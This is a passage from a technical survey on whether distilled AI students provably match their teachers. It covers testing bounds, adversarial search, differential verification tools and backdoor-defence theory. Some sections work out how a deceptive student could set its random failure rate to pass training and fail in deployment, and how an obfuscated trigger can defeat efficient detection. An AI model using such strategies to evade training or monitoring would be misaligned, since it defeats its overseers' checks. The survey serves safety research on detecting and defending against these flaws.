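The chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ steps, after $n$ clean ones, is therefore $m/(n+m+1)$. After a million clean steps, the chance is 0.1 percent for the next thousand steps, 9 percent for the next hundred thousand, and 50 percent for the next million. A clean record is reassuring only about periods much shorter than the record, and a popular product can run more steps in a day than were tested.

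The uniform prior, which Hubinger calls conservative, is pessimistic because it implies an expected failure rate of one half for an untested student. The risk is also lower if a disaster takes several failures. The same post roughly estimates that if one failure has probability $\varepsilon$, then $d$ failures have probability of about $\varepsilon^d$, so the 9 percent above falls below 0.1 percent for a disaster that takes three. Continuing to train the student during deployment might make single failures recoverable, but it would not help with an action that nobody can undo.

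A deceptive student that misbehaves at random would do best to choose the $q$ that maximises $q^n(1-q^m)$, the chance of a clean record in training followed by at least one failure in deployment. The solution is $q^m=n/(n+m)$, so a student that passes training fails in deployment with probability $m/(n+m)$, almost exactly the same as under the uniform prior. The strategy is risky for the student, because training exposes it about 63 percent of the time when $m$ is much smaller than $n$.

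All these figures depend on tests and deployment sharing a distribution. If some inputs are up to $c$ times as common in deployment as in the tests, the bound on the failure rate rises from $3/n$ to as much as $3c/n$. When $c$ is 1,000, three million clean tests only limit the failure rate to one in a thousand. If a hostile user keeps typing a phrase that makes up one in a billion test inputs, $c$ is a billion and the bound exceeds 1, so the tests provide no guarantee. Hubinger suggests deploying a model only in situations that it cannot distinguish from training, but engineers would first need tools that reveal how the model represents the difference between training and deployment.

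### One bad input among many

An adversary need not draw inputs at random, but if it sees only outputs, choosing them carefully may not help. Suppose the student matches its teacher everywhere except on one input of $k$ bits, and every such input is equally likely to be the bad one. Each question rules out one input and reveals nothing about the rest. Whatever order the adversary chooses, it needs on average

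$$\frac{2^k+1}{2}\approx 2^{k-1}$$

questions. For 20 bits that is about half a million, which is feasible with a fast teacher. For 100 bits it is about $6\times10^{29}$, or 20 trillion years at a billion questions a second. A hundred bits is less than seven tokens of text from a vocabulary of 50,000.

The search is easier if the student fails whenever a secret phrase appears anywhere in its input, because one long text can test many phrases. A text of 1,000 tokens contains 995 phrases of six tokens. Even if no phrase were tested twice, finding a random six-token phrase at a billion texts a second would take about 250 million years.

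This limit applies when the student can be observed only through its outputs and its failure is isolated. Many failures of neural networks are not isolated, and the image attacks described earlier succeed because the loss rises gradually on the way to a bad input. An adversary that can follow this rise, or read the student's internal states, may need far fewer questions. The limit also does not apply to proofs that use the network's weights.

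### Corrections from a perfect adversary

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies a learner that must identify an unknown rule from a known list of candidates by asking questions. In a membership query, the learner asks for the rule's answer on one input, much as in an ordinary test. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete guess at the rule and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, which is an input where the guess is wrong. In distillation, the teacher is the unknown rule and the student is the guess. An adversary that always finds a disagreement when one exists is therefore an equivalence oracle, meaning that it answers equivalence queries correctly.

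With such an oracle, the learner can use the halving algorithm:

1. List every candidate consistent with the corrections so far.
2. Build a student that answers each input as the majority of the listed candidates would.
3. Submit this student to the adversary. If the adversary finds a disagreement, strike out every candidate that gave the wrong answer there, and repeat.

Every correction shows that the majority was wrong, so it removes at least half the list. A list of $N$ candidates needs at most about $\log_2 N$ corrections. For example, 1,024 candidates need at most 10. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so it needs at most 16 billion corrections, far fewer than the $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. The bound depends on the number of candidate students and not on the number of inputs, which makes precise the earlier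 claim that adversarial training with an exhaustive search converges.

The bound depends on letting the student use the majority vote even when it is not one of the candidates. Suppose the teacher answers "no" to every $k$-bit string except one secret string, and the candidates are the $2^k$ rules of this form. The majority answers "no" to everything, so the first counterexample is the secret string and one correction is enough. If the student must instead be one of the candidates, it has to guess a particular string, and the oracle may return that string as the counterexample, which removes only one candidate. Angluin shows that the student may then need $2^k-1$ queries. Allowing membership queries too does not improve the worst case.

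Computing a majority over $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ networks is infeasible, but for some simple classes a learner can find the majority without listing the candidates. Suppose a teacher approves a request only if it satisfies every clause on an unknown list, where each clause requires at least one of up to three yes-or-no facts to have a specified value. The learner starts by imposing every possible clause. Whenever the adversary finds a request that the learner wrongly refuses, the learner deletes the clauses that request fails. With 20 facts, this takes at most 68,921 corrections.

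At every stage, this learner approves only requests that the teacher would approve, which is possible because it knows in advance what form the teacher's rule takes. If refusing is always acceptable, the learner satisfies one-sided agreement from the start, and the corrections only make it more useful.

Learning from a small number of corrections can still require a lot of computation. In *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, Angluin (1990) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm using only equivalence queries can exactly identify finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. A neural network trained to imitate a teacher is usually much more complicated than a finite automaton.

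The halving bound also assumes that the adversary is perfect. Angluin considers replacing the oracle with random tests, which needs some care if the learner keeps correcting its student until one batch of tests is clean. Suppose 20 successive students each have just enough disagreements to pass a batch by luck 5 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of them passes is 64 percent. The remedy is to make each batch larger than the last. To keep the total risk below $\delta$ of accepting a student with a disagreement rate above $\varepsilon$, it is enough for the $i$th batch to contain

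$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+i\ln 2\right)$$

tests. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million and $\delta$ at 5 percent, the first batch needs 3.7 million tests and the thirtieth about 24 million. Even then, the result is a student that is probably right on most inputs. In the secret-string example, a number of random tests roughly proportional to $k$ is enough for this weaker goal, because if the tests never produce the secret string, it is probably too rare to affect the average.

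The teacher must also be on the list of candidates. A small student that cannot represent its teacher exactly will always disagree with it on some input, so a perfect adversary never stops. The learner must also permanently discard every candidate that a correction rules out. Gradient descent instead shifts the student's parameters a little after each correction, and a later update can bring an old mistake back. Engineers can keep past corrections in the training data and test them again, but nothing ensures that each correction eliminates half of the remaining possibilities.

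### Errors over many steps

So far each input has stood alone. A student that books travel or writes software takes many actions in sequence, and each one affects what it sees next. Suppose that on every possible history, the student's distribution over actions differs from the teacher's by at most $e$, so that one could run the two side by side and have them choose different actions with probability at most $e$. Until they first choose differently they share the same history, so the chance that they separate within $T$ steps is at most

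$$1-(1-e)^T\le Te$$

If the student and teacher never diverge, the student causes a catastrophe only if the teacher does. The probability of a catastrophe within $T$ steps is therefore at most $Te$ higher under the student than under the teacher.

With $e=0.0001$ and $T=100$, the added risk is at most 1 percent. With $T=100{,}000$, $Te$ is 10, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The more exact expression on the left gives 99.995 percent, which is hardly better. The bound treats every departure from the teacher as harmful, though most may be harmless. To guarantee an added risk below 1 percent over 100,000 steps, $e$ would have to be one in ten million.

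No finite set of tests can show that $e$ is small on every history, but a similar bound holds with the average disagreement on histories that the teacher produces. The student's first departure from the teacher always happens on such a history, because until then the student has done what the teacher would have done. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) states the general result that the student's extra loss is at most about $RT$ times the average disagreement, where $R$ is the largest possible total loss. For a single catastrophe that counts as a loss of 1, this bound is again $Te$, with $e$ now the average disagreement.

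By the rule for clean records, 30 million clean steps would show that this average is below one in ten million. For a deterministic student and teacher, engineers could also test whole tasks of 100,000 steps. They would need 300 runs without any departure to show that the chance of departing in a run is below 1 percent. Those runs would contain 30 million steps, as many as the first test needs.

However, the average doesn't measure disagreement in other environments. If a company trains a student on its own office systems and sells it to a hospital, the teacher's histories at the hospital will be different, and the student might disagree with the teacher on all of them. A bound that covers every history would still hold at the hospital.

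The total error can grow faster when mistakes are counted at every step. A student that has left the teacher's usual path may face situations it never trained on and keep making mistakes until the task ends. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the number of extra mistakes by $T^2\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the teacher's own states. In the worst case, an error rate of 0.0001 could lead to 100 mistakes in a task of 1,000 steps, compared with an average of 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

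Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The student acts, and the teacher records what it would have done in each state the student reached. The student then trains on all the records so far, and the cycle repeats, so the student learns how the teacher would recover from the student's mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human teacher and on *Super Mario Bros.* with a planning program as the teacher. It did better than earlier methods on both.

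DAgger reduces the bound to about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ now measures error on the states that the successive students visit, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and errors grow only in proportion to the length of the task, but if a mistake spoils everything after it, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and DAgger loses its advantage. For a single irreversible catastrophe with a cost of 1, the bound is $T\varepsilon$, which has the same form as before. DAgger also collects data by letting an unfinished student act, so dangerous tasks require a simulator or a way to stop the student in time.

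More recent theory questions how much the student's own practice adds even when mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues prove that plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, can match interactive methods in the worst case. Their result requires that the teacher be deterministic and in the student's class, and that the student use the same parameters at every step. After $n$ demonstrations, the extra loss is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

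$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate students. The length of the task does not appear except through $R$. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the normalised loss worse.

The guarantee is harder to obtain for large models. For the billion-parameter network above, bringing the added risk of a catastrophe below 1 percent would take about nine trillion demonstrations. Networks usually learn from far fewer demonstrations than such a calculation suggests, but a guarantee based on fewer would need a different argument.

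The result also depends on the quality of the demonstrations. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), some of the teacher's actions are random noise, and the student must learn what the teacher would do without it. The number of recorded demonstrations needed can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. If 1 percent of actions are noise, only about four in 100,000 recordings of 1,000 steps contain none. According to *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026), the number grows only polynomially if the student practises under the teacher's supervision and the noise process is known.

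Experiments also suggest that the assumption about the student's class matters. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) measured imitation in tasks of 50 to 450 steps where the student saw only part of the situation. Loss grew strongly with task length for plain imitation and less for DAgger. The paper concludes that the main cause may be a student that cannot represent its teacher's behaviour, rather than too few demonstrations, in which case more data of the same kind would not fix it.

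For language models, the method closest to DAgger is on-policy distillation. It works only if the teacher's judgement is still useful where the student has gone wrong. Di and colleagues cite findings that the teacher's guidance becomes less effective as the student's text grows longer. But *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) reports that teachers can often recover from the student's mistakes. In its experiments, the teacher took over late in a task, at the states where an untrained student disagreed with it most. In every environment, the teacher did better from those states than the student had. This is good evidence that $u$ was small in those tasks, but it does not carry over to actions that cannot be undone.

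### Students that ask for help

If a mistake might be irreversible, the student could consult the teacher before acting. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does this in a world that never resets. It keeps a list of models of the teacher and updates their probabilities each time it sees the teacher act. At each step, it gives each action the lowest probability that any of the most probable models assigns to it. It asks the teacher with the remaining probability.

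For example, suppose there are two possible actions and three models of the teacher are still plausible. The models give the first action probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the second 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks the teacher with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the true model is among the three, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the teacher would.

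The imitator considers more models, including less probable ones, when the parameter $\alpha$ is smaller. If the true model starts with probability $w$, the imitator keeps considering it forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. The probability that the imitator asks the teacher a question also tends to zero over time, and events that would be very unlikely under the teacher remain unlikely under the imitator.

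Cohen and colleagues tried this on a toy problem in which an imitator learns to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting from about half a million possible models. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the teacher about 487 times, which was roughly 4 percent of the steps that called for a choice, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

The proven bounds are much weaker than this performance. Even with two actions, 100 steps and an imitator that knows the teacher's policy from the start, their formula limits the probability of a bad event to less than 100 percent only if the event's probability under the teacher is below about $10^{-39}$. The theorem proves that such imitators can exist, which nobody had shown for worlds without resets, but it gives no usable safety margin. It also requires the true model to be on the list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that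 this is often unrealistic and that they have no general guidance for choosing $\alpha$.

Ordinary training produces one network rather than a list of models with probabilities. Hubinger mentions a cruder version in which engineers train several students and act only when all of them agree. If at least one student is acceptable, every decision they agree on is acceptable. This helps only if the students fail on different inputs, and students that learned from the same teacher on the same data may well fail on the same ones.

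Cohen's imitator asks less and less often as it learns. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that this is not safe in general. In the worst case, a learner that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor would always avoid one. Learning theory usually requires only that the average error per step tend to zero, which would hide the problem. Even a low average of one failure in 1,000 steps amounts to 1,000 failures in a million steps. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total added risk to tend to zero.

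They prove that if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn, a learner can achieve this while asking the mentor less and less often. One sufficient condition is that an opponent who chooses the inputs can force only a limited number of mistakes on the best possible learner. The halving algorithm provides this kind of limit. A weaker condition is enough if the opponent cannot concentrate on particular inputs, but then the result does not cover a hostile user who has found the exact phrase that makes a student fail.

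Their learner must also be able to tell when a situation is unfamiliar. The proof assumes that if two situations are close together, the mentor's action in one is nearly as safe in the other. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) takes the same approach where actions have lasting effects, and its agent asks for help whenever its state is far from those it has already asked about. For a language model, this approach depends on how one measures distance. Two prescriptions that differ only in the position of a decimal point are almost identical as text, and a student that treated them as the same situation would not ask about the second after asking about the first.

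## Proofs of agreement and the limits of computation

A student that asks its teacher for help needs access to the teacher for as long as it is in use. A proof of worst-case agreement, called a certificate, would remove that need because engineers complete it before deployment. Unlike a search that finds no disagreement, a certificate also covers inputs that nobody thought to try.

### Allowing more attacks to shorten the proof

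Christiano's 2018 survey treats search and proof as duals, two views of one optimisation problem. The adversary searches for an input where the student and teacher disagree greatly. The crudest proof that no such input exists lists the disagreement on every input. The number of inputs grows exponentially with input length, which makes both the list and the adversary's search impractical for long inputs. Christiano suggests letting the adversary choose from a larger set of attacks. If designers choose this set well, it has a simpler shape than the original, so it is easier to search and a short argument can rule out every attack in it at once.

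Suppose, for example, that an input is a ring of 101 bits, and that the student's score departs from the teacher's by one point at every place where a 0 follows a 1. Listing all the inputs would take $2.5\times10^{30}$ rows. Now let each position $x_i$ hold any number from 0 to 1, and let each place contribute $\min(x_i,\,1-x_{i+1})$, which gives the original count when the positions hold whole bits. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds their average, so

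$$\sum_i \min(x_i,\,1-x_{i+1})\;\le\;\frac12\sum_i\,(x_i+1-x_{i+1})=\frac{101}{2}=50.5$$

because the $x$ terms cancel around the ring. This one line covers every input, including fractional ones that no user could send. It costs a little accuracy, since setting every position to one half gives 50.5, while the worst real input gives 50.

Proof methods differ in which unreal attacks they allow. Christiano notes that in some linear programming proofs, the adversary in effect attacks an extrapolation of the network. Pseudo-inputs apply the same idea to situations where nobody can write a formal specification. The overseer's judgement replaces the formal check, and Christiano expected the dual to have a statistical meaning instead of being a certificate in the usual sense.

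### The order of the bounds

Write $d(x)$ for the disagreement on a real input $x$ in $X$. Let $\tilde X$ be a larger set that contains $X$, and let $\tilde d$ be a measure of disagreement on $\tilde X$ that is never smaller than $d$ on a real input. Then

$$\max_{x\in X} d(x)\;\le\;\max_{x\in\tilde X}\tilde d(x)\;\le\;U$$

where $U$ is any proven upper bound on the relaxed maximum. The first inequality holds because every real input is still available to the adversary and counts for at least as much as before. If $U$ is within the tolerance, it is a certificate.

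A gradient search over $\tilde X$ returns a point $\hat x$ that is only guaranteed to satisfy $\tilde d(\hat x)\le\max_{\tilde X}\tilde d$, so the value it finds could be above or below the true maximum. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5, the true maximum is 0.6 and the relaxed maximum is 0.9. A search that gets stuck at 0.3 makes the student look safe when it is not, so a relaxed search that finds no violation doesn't prove that the student is within tolerance. A failed proof is also inconclusive, because a student whose true maximum is 0.4 might still have a relaxed maximum of 0.9.

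However, relaxation can make a search more reliable. In the ring example, the relaxed quantity has no false peaks, so a gradient search finds its maximum. The experiments that alter a student's internal states also rely on gradient searches, but they use deep networks, where false peaks may exist.

The first inequality can also fail. If the adversary changes internal states, the inequality holds only when the permitted changes are large enough to reach every state that a real input could produce. If the adversary offers descriptions, it holds only when the overseer never underestimates the harm.

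### Verifying two networks together

Most of the tools below push a whole region of inputs through a network at once. This is easy for the linear steps but harder for the ReLU, a common unit that outputs $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. If $z$ has the same sign throughout the region, the unit is linear there. If $z$ can lie anywhere between $-1$ and $1$, the tool can relax the unit by allowing any output between $z/2$ and $z/2+1/2$, a band that always contains the true output.

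Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a small network that computes $x_1+x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ for inputs between 0 and 1. Its output never exceeds 2, but the band just described gives a bound of 2.5, and the wider band they use gives 3. In a deep network, these overestimates build up from layer to layer.

The slack is especially damaging when a tool analyses two networks separately and then subtracts the results. Take a teacher and a student with one input $x$ between 0 and 1:

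$$T(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad S(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.9)$$

The teacher's output lies between 0 and 1. The two terms of the student lie between 0 and 1 and between 0 and 0.01, so interval arithmetic places its output between $-0.01$ and 1. Subtracting these ranges allows a gap of up to $1-(-0.01)=1.01$. But if we subtract the formulas first, the shared term cancels and leaves

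$$T(x)-S(x)=0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.9)\le 0.01$$

The separate analysis does not account for both networks receiving the same $x$. Splitting the range into 100 pieces would reduce its bound to 0.02, but splitting requires too much computation when there are hundreds of inputs.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, built a tool on this observation. It pairs each neuron of one network with its counterpart in the other and bounds their difference layer by layer. If $u$ and $v$ are the values entering a layer in the two networks, and $W$ and $W'$ are the layer's weights, then

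$$Wu-W'v=W(u-v)+(W-W')v$$

The new difference is therefore small if the old difference and the change in the weights are both small. When the final bound is too loose, the tool splits the region along the input that seems to affect the difference most and tries again. As a first test, Paulsen and colleagues tried to prove that a network agrees with an exact copy of itself. Their tool succeeded in less than a second, while two leading verifiers for single networks failed, one of them after several hours.

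The main tests of ReluDiff compared 49 networks with copies whose weights used 16 bits instead of 32. The networks steered aircraft away from collisions, read handwritten digits or recognised human activities from phone sensors, and had between 300 and 4,096 hidden neurons. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, and no competing tool proved more than 413. On the largest network, a digit reader with four layers of 1,024 neurons, it proved only 22 of 100 properties when every pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 grey levels. The tolerance for that network was 1 point, on scores that typically ran from $-10$ to 10.

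*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) tightened the bounds by using tilted planes instead of flat ones. On the same digit reader, it could handle changes of up to 6 grey levels in every pixel. With 27 pixels free to take any value and the rest fixed, it proved 83 of 100 properties. These regions are large for the field, but a region of 6 grey levels around one picture contains less than one part in $10^{1000}$ of all possible pictures.

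Two networks that give nearly equal scores can still choose different answers when the top two scores are almost tied, because a small difference can reverse their order. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, found that bounding the difference between the networks' scores does not help prove that two classifiers always choose the same answer, and slows the proof down. They therefore require the same answer only where the first network's confidence is at least $\delta$.

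This helps because a confident network scores its answer well above the alternatives. If it gives its answer a probability of at least $\delta$, that answer's score leads every other score by at least $\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$. If no score differs between the networks by more than $\tau$, the second network's lead is smaller by at most $2\tau$. At 90 percent confidence the lead is at least about 2.2, so if every score is proven to differ by less than about 1.1, the two networks must give the same answer. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the same inequality to extend a robustness proof from a pruned network to the original.

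Teuber and colleagues tried this on networks that classify sprays of particles for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The second network in each pair was a copy of the first with some connections pruned, then trained further. Their tool proved 77 properties, against 18 for a leading general verifier, over regions much wider than the neighbourhood of one example. But for a few networks, its proofs covered only inputs classified with at least 99.99999 percent confidence, which excludes most inputs of interest.

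The more recent *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the demand by certifying that the gap stays within tolerance on a stated share of a region, such as 99.99 percent of its volume. The certificate does not cover the remaining 0.01 percent, which is where an adversary would look. For an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons, after 5 percent of it was pruned, this approach extended the certified radius from 0.31 to 0.37.

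Athavale and colleagues compare two runs of a single network on slightly different inputs and aim to cover the whole input space. Their tool can handle one layer of 500 neurons or six layers of 50, while the previous best method could handle only 15 neurons.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) works on large models, but it checks whether two programs carry out the same computation. It does this by matching parts of one program to parts of the other with exact rewriting rules. Such rules cannot match a distilled student to its teacher, because the two compute different functions.

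Tools that compare networks depend on the networks being similar internally. *MUC-G4* (2025), which reuses proofs about a network to verify its compressed version, works less well after pruning than after rounding the weights, apparently because pruning changes more of the network's internal activity. A distilled student usually has fewer layers than its teacher and its own weights, so its neurons have no natural counterparts in the teacher. Teuber and colleagues mention student-teacher training as an application of equivalence proofs, but their method needs networks of equal depth and may lose its advantage as the weights diverge. Li and colleagues leave both distillation and transformers, the architecture of current language models, to future work. For now, these proofs work much better for compressed copies of small networks than for distilled students.

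### Certificates for nearby distributions

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, certify a bound on the average loss instead of the maximum. The bound holds for every distribution near the one that produced the training data. They measure nearness by Wasserstein distance, which in their experiments is the smallest average squared distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. A limit of 0.01 therefore allows every input to move by 0.1, or one input in 10,000 to move by 10.

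Let $\rho$ be the budget, $P_0$ the original distribution, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ the training examples, $\ell$ the loss and $c$ the cost of a move. For any price $\gamma\ge 0$, with high probability,

$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_z\big\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)\big\}+\epsilon_n$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is a statistical error that shrinks as $n$ grows. The adversary pays $\gamma$ for each unit of cost and makes whichever move gains the most after paying. Suppose the loss rises by 1 for each unit of distance in one direction. With $\rho=0.01$ and $\gamma=5$, the best move has length 0.1 and gains $0.1-0.05=0.05$. Adding $\gamma\rho=0.05$ gives a bound 0.1 above the original average (ignoring $\epsilon_n$), which is exactly the damage from shifting every input by 0.1.

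In distillation, the loss could be the disagreement between student and teacher. The certificate is useful only if the inner maximum is computable. If the loss is smooth and the penalty weight is large enough, the penalty curves upward faster than the loss can, so the expression in braces has a single peak and a gradient search finds it. A large penalty weight corresponds to a small perturbation budget, so the method provides robustness to small or moderate perturbations. Both student and teacher would also have to be smooth, which excludes ReLU networks and human teachers.

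Sinha and colleagues trained a digit classifier with smooth activation functions, and with the penalty they chose, the single-peak condition held for 98 percent of the training examples. Training took five to ten times as long as usual, and the network kept at least 99 percent accuracy on ordinary test images. On synthetic data, the certificate was almost tight near the level of robustness reached in training. But their plots leave out the statistical error term $\epsilon_n$, and they concede that the full bound may be too large for security-critical use.

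A certificate that covers only nearby distributions also excludes the most important case for hidden triggers, a hostile user who sends nothing but the trigger. Suppose the trigger lies at a distance of 10 from ordinary inputs, and the budget limits the average squared distance that inputs can move. With a budget of 0.01, the adversary can turn one input in 10,000 into the trigger, which barely changes the average agreement between student and teacher. The hostile user turns every input into the trigger, so the average squared distance is about 100. This is 10,000 times the budget, and the certificate does not apply.

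### The cost of an exact answer

Exact verification would avoid this slack, but it can take far too long. Both networks are linear in any region where no ReLU switches on or off, so the largest gap there is easy to find. But 300 ReLUs have $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, patterns of on and off. A clever method can skip most of them in favourable cases.

Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard. A method that always found it efficiently would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient solution, such as deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks ever choose different answers is similarly hard, and cite an earlier proof for deciding whether their outputs ever differ by more than a numerical tolerance. Anyone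 can check a proposed counterexample by running both networks on it once, but when none exists, there is no known kind of proof that is always short.

These results concern the networks that are hardest to verify, and the ones engineers train may be easier. Somebody who wants to hide a failure would make a network hard to verify, but Christiano points out that designers are free to train a student that is easy to verify, and may only need to certify a property that it satisfies by a wide margin. A student that stays far inside the tolerance can pass even with loose bounds.

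### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, start from a cryptographic result that no efficient method can find some planted differences between models. They therefore give the defender an easier task, which is to inspect one input as it arrives and decide whether it is the trigger. They define the task as a game:

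1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no function $f$ from a known class.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must tell which.

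In distillation, $f$ would be a faithful student and $f^*$ the same student with a rare flaw. The defender can read the full description of the function it receives, but it never sees both functions together.

Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, $f$ could have the odd exception and $f^*$ could lack it, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

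With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$ times this dimension, up to one half, the error rate of a blind guess. The defender labels somewhat fewer than $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Each sample has at least an 80 percent chance of containing no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the new function usually reflects only the normal behaviour.

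A rarer flaw is therefore easier to defend against, although it is harder to find by random testing. A class of VC dimension $D$ contains at least $2^D$ functions, so a network with a billion 16-bit parameters has a VC dimension of at most 16 billion. The proof's constants give an error of at most about $15D\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs the flaw affects. This error is below 1 percent if the flaw affects fewer than one input in 24 trillion. But the general method takes exponential time, so the bound doesn't show what a defender with realistic computing power could achieve.

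If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, then an efficient defence also exists. For polynomial-size circuits, which can express almost any practical program, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists, under two cryptographic assumptions. One assumption is that there is a way to scramble programs so that any two with the same behaviour become impossible to tell apart. An attacker can then change a program's answer on one input, the trigger, and scramble the program so that the defender cannot recognise the change even when shown the trigger.

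Defending a decision tree takes much less computation. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and gives its answer at a leaf. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the tree has 1,000 leaves, and the flaw affects at most one input in $2^{40}$. For the flaw to be this rare, the trigger must reach a leaf at least 20 questions deep in either the original tree or the altered one. A random input reaches such a deep leaf in the original tree less than 0.1 percent of the time, so the trigger almost certainly reaches one in the altered tree. The defender can therefore reject any input that needs 20 or more questions.

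This defence is based on how the function computes its answer and requires no learning. Christiano and colleagues call such methods mechanistic and consider them more promising for AI systems that behave well only in training. Relearning the function may fail for these systems because a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour. A natural flaw also may not meet the random-trigger condition.

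Mechanistic defences that look for unusual patterns at the individual gates of a logical formula can fail. Thomas Read found two formulas whose outputs differ on only one input, yet every pattern of inputs occurs at each gate of the altered formula at least one-eighth of the time. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled circuits, although a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. A defender might also have the training data and earlier versions of the network. In Christiano and colleagues' construction, a defender with the original secret key could easily spot the trigger.

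### Proving a fast student against a slow teacher

Shah objected that a proof verifying a fast student against a slow, trusted model would need far more queries to the slow model than training does. Christiano replied that verifying an easy property might take little extra computation.

The work on pairs of networks partly supports both Shah and Christiano. These tools do not query the teacher one input at a time, so the relevant number is how many regions they must process. For one property of the collision-avoidance networks, a single-network tool needed more than 66 million regions and ReluDiff needed 66,000. If each region took a minute of a slow teacher's time, the single-network tool would take about 125 years and ReluDiff about 46 days. Shah's ratio therefore depends heavily on the method. But those networks have only five inputs, and Paulsen and colleagues leave open whether splitting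 regions works as well with many more inputs. Christiano's point about easy properties fits the finding that proofs reach further when they require agreement only where the teacher is confident.

A more basic problem is that these tools need the teacher's weights. A group of people has no weights, and a tree search is not a single network that a tool could pair with the student. Somebody would first have to train a model of the teacher, and the proof would then show only that the student matches this model, including its rare errors. Christiano proposes avoiding this by starting amplification with a teacher simple enough to model reliably, perhaps one that answers only a narrow range of questions or follows explicit rules of reasoning instead of relying on a person. Each verified student would then help form the trusted teacher for the next round.

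Numerical tolerances can grow quickly in such a chain. Suppose each proof allows a gap of 0.01, and the amplified system can magnify a gap in its copies of the student tenfold. The second student may then be off by $0.1+0.01=0.11$ and the third by 1.11. A proof of one-sided agreement would avoid this growth if a system built from acceptable parts were always acceptable, but that condition would need its own proof.

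## How often trained students depart from their teachers

Most evidence on how closely distilled students follow their teachers comes from running both on the same test inputs and comparing their answers, because proofs do not yet cover these students. When no adversary has chosen the inputs, the results describe ordinary use.

### Students with enough capacity to copy

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished between a student's accuracy and its fidelity (how closely it matches its teacher), which are often conflated. They measured fidelity as the share of test inputs on which student and teacher rank the same answer first, and also reported the average KL divergence from teacher to student.

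Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so agreement figures need a control. A model with 75 percent accuracy and another with 95 percent must agree on at least 70 percent of inputs, even if they were trained independently. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a second student on a different teacher and measured how well it matched the first teacher. This second student often matched the first teacher nearly as well as the student trained to copy it.

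When the teacher was a small network that reads digits, a student of the same design agreed with it on over 99 percent of test images, given enough teacher-labelled images to train on. Agreement was lower on a harder task, CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. There the teacher was a deeper network called ResNet-56, and a student of the same design agreed with it on less than 80 percent of test images, even after the researchers added synthetic images to the training data. When the teacher was a group of five such networks, the best student agreed with it on 86 percent.

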